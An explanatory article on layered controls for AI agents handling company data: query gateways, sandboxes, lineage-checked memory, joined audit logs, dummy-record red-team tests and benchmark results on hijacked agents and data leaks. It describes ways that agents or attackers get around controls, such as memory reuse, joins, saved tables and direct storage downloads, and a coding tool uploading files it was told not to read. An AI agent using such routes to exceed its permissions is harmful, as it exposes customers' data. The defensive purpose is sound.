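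If the token is missing or invalid, the gateway should refuse the query rather than fall back to a default identity. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, an agent that could hide its identity would escape its own narrower rules and get the broadest access the data's owner allows any agent. The platform therefore attaches the identity separately from the arguments the agent writes.

Work that passes between agents is harder to control. The gateway can check a query only against the identity of the agent that sends it, and Millstone and colleagues do not try to secure messages between agents. If the finance director's agent sends EU orders to Ana's agent in a message, Ana's agent receives them without making a query, so the gateway has nothing to check. The sandbox's network rules could block a direct connection between them, but a platform that lets agents cooperate will usually allow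 some channel.

### Copies, joins and saved tables

A row filter applies to a table and doesn't automatically follow the rows that a query returns. Snowflake's *Understanding row access policies* explains that when someone creates a new table from a query on a protected one, the new table holds the rows that person could see but has no row policy of its own. A clone, however, keeps the original table's policies.

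Suppose the finance director asks an agent to save October's orders as `orders_october`. She is allowed to see every region, so the new table includes EU orders, and it has no filter. If Ana's role can read new tables in that part of the database, her agent can query them. A gateway that refuses any table without a rule for Ana would block that query, but one that relies on the database's own policies would allow it.

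Destroying the sandbox removes local copies but not tables that the script saved in the warehouse. The company could attach a policy to such a table when creating it, which Snowflake supports. It could also restrict agents to a temporary area that it empties after each run.

Joins can undo a mask. Ana's rows have no email addresses, but if she can also read a delivery log that lists order numbers and emails, her script can recover the addresses by matching order numbers, using only queries the gateway permits. A rule that masks every column labelled "email", in any table, keeps this particular join from revealing them.

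Facts that emerge only when answers are combined have no such label. In at least three of the six systems they tested, Wang and colleagues could piece together protected information from queries that were each permitted.

### Results that an agent remembers

Many agents save results in a memory that outlives the sandbox and that later tasks can search. Some companies let several agents share the same memory. When an agent answers from memory, it sends no query to the database, so the row and column rules never apply.

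*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, October 2026) gives an example. A finance agent uses customers' incomes and transactions to pick out 12,400 high-value customers, and saves the list. A marketing agent then asks for high-value customers. The marketing agent isn't allowed to use income data, but the saved list contains no incomes, so a memory system that checks only content, owner and role will return it.

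Their remedy is to store each result with its lineage, a record of the tables, columns and filters that produced it. If the steps of a calculation used the sets of columns *C₁*, *C₂* and so on, and *R* is the company's list of sensitive columns, then the sensitive columns behind a result *a* are:

*T(a)* = (*C₁* ∪ *C₂* ∪ …) ∩ *R*

The memory gives the result to a department only if that department may read every column in *T(a)*. If not, the memory looks for an older result that qualifies. If it finds none, the agent has to compute the answer from data the department may use.

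Sangaraju and Vissa simulated this with two sets of tables. Without the lineage check, the leak rate was 18.8% for the simpler set and 25.5% for the more complex one. The check reduced it to zero, which follows from the design as long as the lineage is complete. With the check, agents could reuse saved results for only about 82% of requests instead of 96%, and had to run a new query for the rest.

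Incomplete lineage weakened the protection. When the system recorded only half the columns, the leak rates were 16.3% and 10.3%. Leaks disappeared once it recorded 75% of the columns for the simpler tables and 90% for the others.

Sangaraju and Vissa's test with a real agent was very small, and they call it a demonstration of feasibility. They used a sample sales database with four departments, and a program extracted the lineage from the agent's SQL. In nine exchanges between departments, the check blocked two unsafe results and nothing leaked. But in the simulation, a memory without any check leaked in 18.8% of exchanges, and at that rate it would still have about a 15% chance of no leaks in nine exchanges.

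The program that extracts lineage can also miss columns hidden behind a database view or a stored procedure. Sangaraju and Vissa argue that this causes only unnecessary refusals, because the system treats a result as fully sensitive when extraction fails. That argument holds when the program detects the failure, but if it records the view's harmless-looking name and reports success, the memory may release a result it should have withheld.

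The check also covers only columns, so it wouldn't enforce Ana's regional limit, which applies to rows. Suppose the finance director's agent saves the company-wide refund rate of 7%. The calculation used only columns that Ana may read, so the check would let her read the figure from memory even though it includes EU orders. The lineage records the filters behind each result, so a stricter check could compare them with Ana's.

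A simpler approach is to give each user and agent a separate memory. Podala Narasimha recommends something close to this, and requires a review before material from untrusted sources enters long-term memory. Separating memories loses much of the benefit of sharing results, but the company doesn't need a perfect record of how it produced each result.

### Joining the two logs

The sandbox and the gateway each record only part of a run. Suppose the software that starts Ana's sandbox assigns it the identifier `7f3a`, and both logs include that identifier:

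| Time | Log | Entry for run `7f3a` |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Query | Returned 400 rows of `orders` to Ana's refund agent, emails masked |
| 10:02:13 | Sandbox | The script wrote a compressed file |
| 10:02:14 | Sandbox | The proxy refused a connection to an unknown address |

Viewed separately, the query log shows an ordinary, permitted read, and the sandbox log shows a refused connection that might be a library checking for updates. Together, they show that the script tried to contact an unknown server three seconds after it received customer records. They also show which data was at risk, so an investigator can rule out the 600 EU rows.

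Emeni (2026), in *How to govern AI-agent code execution in enterprise environments*, recommends using a run or trace identifier to join records in this way. The guide was written for Northflank, which sells sandboxes. According to the guide, the company's audit logs cover access and changes to the platform, but the application has to record the agent's commands and the results of its tool calls.

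As with Ana's identity, the script must not be able to set the identifier, or an attacker could make a suspicious query look like part of someone else's run.

Joined logs can also help the policy engine make decisions. Rose and colleagues describe a human resources worker who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. A system that considers past behaviour can raise an alert if the worker suddenly opens more than 100, even though the policy permits each request. Agents' tasks vary more than an employee's routine, so similar alerts for agents may produce more false alarms.

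Some leaks appear in neither log. If the sandbox's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, its log shows the destination but not the data. Neither log shows what the model did with rows that the script printed. The logs also need protection, because a log that stores full query results becomes another copy of the customer data. It is safer to record the columns and the number of rows. Millstone and colleagues advise keeping audit records minimal and short-lived, while ensuring that the company can trace important policy changes to a person.

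### Attacking the set-up with dummy records

A company can find out whether its rules work by attempting the forbidden actions itself. For Ana's case, it could make a test copy of `orders` and add two fictional customers, one in the EU and one in the US, each with a unique name. It would then run these tests from inside her agent's sandbox:

| Test | Correct result | What a different result reveals |
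|---|---|---|
| Query the dummy EU customer | No rows | The row filter has failed |
| Connect to the warehouse directly | Refusal | The gateway is not the only route |
| Download the table's file from storage | Refusal | The script can get around the query rules |
| Send the dummy US record to an unlisted test server | Refusal and a log entry | The network rules or the log have failed |
| Use another run's token | Refusal | The gateway does not verify identity properly |
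| Query all orders | 400 US rows plus the dummy US customer | The rules return too much, or block permitted work |

The last test matters because a gateway that refuses everything would pass the others. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests agents' memory for "leaks", where an agent receives a secret it has no right to see, and "misses", where it fails to find one it is entitled to. The test uses four groups of six agents. One agent in each group stores two secrets with unique markers, and all 24 agents then search for all eight.

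After the tests, the company should search for the two dummy names in the model's context, the agent's memory, saved tables and outgoing traffic. The EU name should not appear anywhere in Ana's run, and the US name should not appear outside the company. A search for the exact name will miss an encoded copy, so finding nothing doesn't prove that no data left the company.

Roy and Narang describe in *AI Agent Governance* how a researcher called Cereblab used dummy secrets to find a leak in the coding tool Grok Build. Cereblab planted the secrets in a code repository, intercepted the tool's traffic, and found them in a background upload to cloud storage. In a test with a 12 GB repository, the tool had sent out about 5.1 GiB before the recording stopped.

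The upload included files that the researcher had told the agent not to read. The model may not have read them, but the agent's supporting software packaged and sent them anyway. Tests should therefore monitor all traffic from the sandbox, and the sandbox should confine that software as well as the code the agent writes. The researcher reports that uploads of whole repositories stopped on 13 July 2026.

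The company also needs to know whether each control works without the other. Podala Narasimha proposes switching off the layers in front of a control and checking that it still prevents the harm. Using only dummy data, the company could disable the row filter and confirm that the EU record reaches the script but cannot leave the sandbox. It could then restore the filter, open the network, and confirm that only the US record can leave.

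### When a policy file does nothing

In September 2026, GitHub released a tool that checks the settings files companies use to control Copilot. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced".

Such a failure is easy to miss because the agent keeps working and may even complete more tasks. Nobody complains that a rule has stopped working, as they soon would if it blocked too much and kept them from doing their jobs.

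Convective recommends starting a new session after every policy change and checking which rules the agent has loaded. It also suggests keeping a script of actions that should be blocked and running it after each change, since a software update can disable a rule that used to work. Snowflake has a function that simulates a query in a different context, so an administrator can check what Ana's role would see. This tests the rule, but not whether a script can reach the data another way.

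Some tools also run commands unsandboxed when the sandbox fails to start. Claude Code does this by default, while GitHub's local sandbox for Copilot stops with an error. But GitHub's local sandbox doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote machines, so it no longer applies once a developer moves a task to the cloud. Convective advises listing every place where an agent can run and marking which ones the policy covers.

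### Delay and complexity

Running two controls takes more time and work than running one. Snowflake normally counts a table's rows in milliseconds because it already stores the total. With a row policy, it has to scan the table to count the rows this user may see. Snowflake notes that such a query is not typical of real workloads, and AWS and Databricks measured mostly modest overheads. For a question like Ana's, the agent will often wait longer for the model than for the controls.

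Outages are a more serious problem. Rose and colleagues point out that work suffers whenever people cannot reach an enforcement point. If every agent must use one gateway, its failure stops all of them. Running copies of the gateway in several places reduces the risk. Letting queries bypass a broken gateway would keep the agents working, but an attacker could then evade the query rules by overloading the gateway.

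The rules also need continual maintenance. Podala Narasimha warns that policies spread across several tools can become inconsistent over time, and Millstone and colleagues want each data description used by the rules to have a named owner. If someone renames the `region` column, for example, the company has to update Ana's filter at the same time.

A company can save effort by matching the controls to the task. Emeni suggests that a script that only analyses a supplied file needs a temporary workspace with no network access and no credentials. If the file contains only public data, row rules would add nothing. Ana's task needs both sandbox and query controls because it combines private records with text from strangers.

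### Failures that both layers share

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that no single control fully protects an agent's use of tools, and reports a consensus for combining several independent controls. The benefit of combining them depends heavily on how independent they are.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the row filter fails in 1% of attacks and the network rules also fail in 1%. An outsider gets the EU rows only if both fail, which happens in 0.01% of attacks if the failures are independent. Now suppose that in 0.5% of attacks, the attacker takes over an administrator's account that controls both layers. Both layers then fail in about 0.51% of attacks, roughly 50 times as often. Making the filter or the network rules more reliable would barely reduce that rate.

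The two layers back each other up against outsiders, but the sandbox doesn't hide the EU rows from Ana, so she can see them if the row filter fails.

Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator who can change the policy engine's rules may make mistakes or unapproved changes. They also warn that a compromised policy component can allow access to resources that should be blocked. The login system is another shared weakness. Anyone who can log in as the finance director can get all 1,000 rows through the gateway. The sandbox would still block the transfer, unless the same login can also edit its allowlist.

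To address this objection, different accounts, and preferably different people, should control the sandbox and the data rules. Snowflake's row policies support this, because a central administrator can apply them even to a table's owner. The company should also store the record of policy changes where neither administrator can alter it. A small company may have only one person for both jobs, and even a large one usually has a single login system, so some shared risk will remain.

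### The lack of direct measurements

There is little direct evidence on how well the two controls work together. Millstone and colleagues tested only a gateway.

The closest test is *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), which also combines two boundaries. When an agent reads a protected document, a gateway keeps the original and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. When the agent asks to send the document, a policy engine must approve that exact request. A separate program then checks the approval, retrieves the original and sends it. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the program doesn't send the document.

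Ma and Schmid compared SecureClaw with other defences on three sets of attacks, using GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded or data leaked.

| Defence | AgentDojo (hijacked actions) | Agent Security Bench (hijacked actions) | AgentLeak (leaked data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.48% | 91.65% | 93.95% |
| Faramesh | 22.89% | 0% | 93.95% |
| SecureClaw | 0.64% | 0% | 3.23% |

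Faramesh, one of the rival defences, stopped every attack in Agent Security Bench but did not reduce leaks in AgentLeak, which also counts data that agents pass to one another. This fits the argument that blocking harmful actions doesn't protect data an agent already holds. SecureClaw reduced success on harmless AgentDojo tasks from 70.10% to 60.82%.

These results don't transfer directly to Ana's case. The test used a small, older model, and the agents called tools instead of running their own Python. SecureClaw also withholds the original data from the agent, while Ana's script needs actual rows to calculate refund rates.

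Part of the case for combining the controls doesn't depend on such tests, because a script cannot send rows it never received. But that reasoning doesn't show how often a real company will leave a second route open or load a broken policy file. Podala Narasimha proposes an experiment that would help, which would run the same attacks with no controls, with each layer alone and with all of them together, and record both the harm and the useful work completed.
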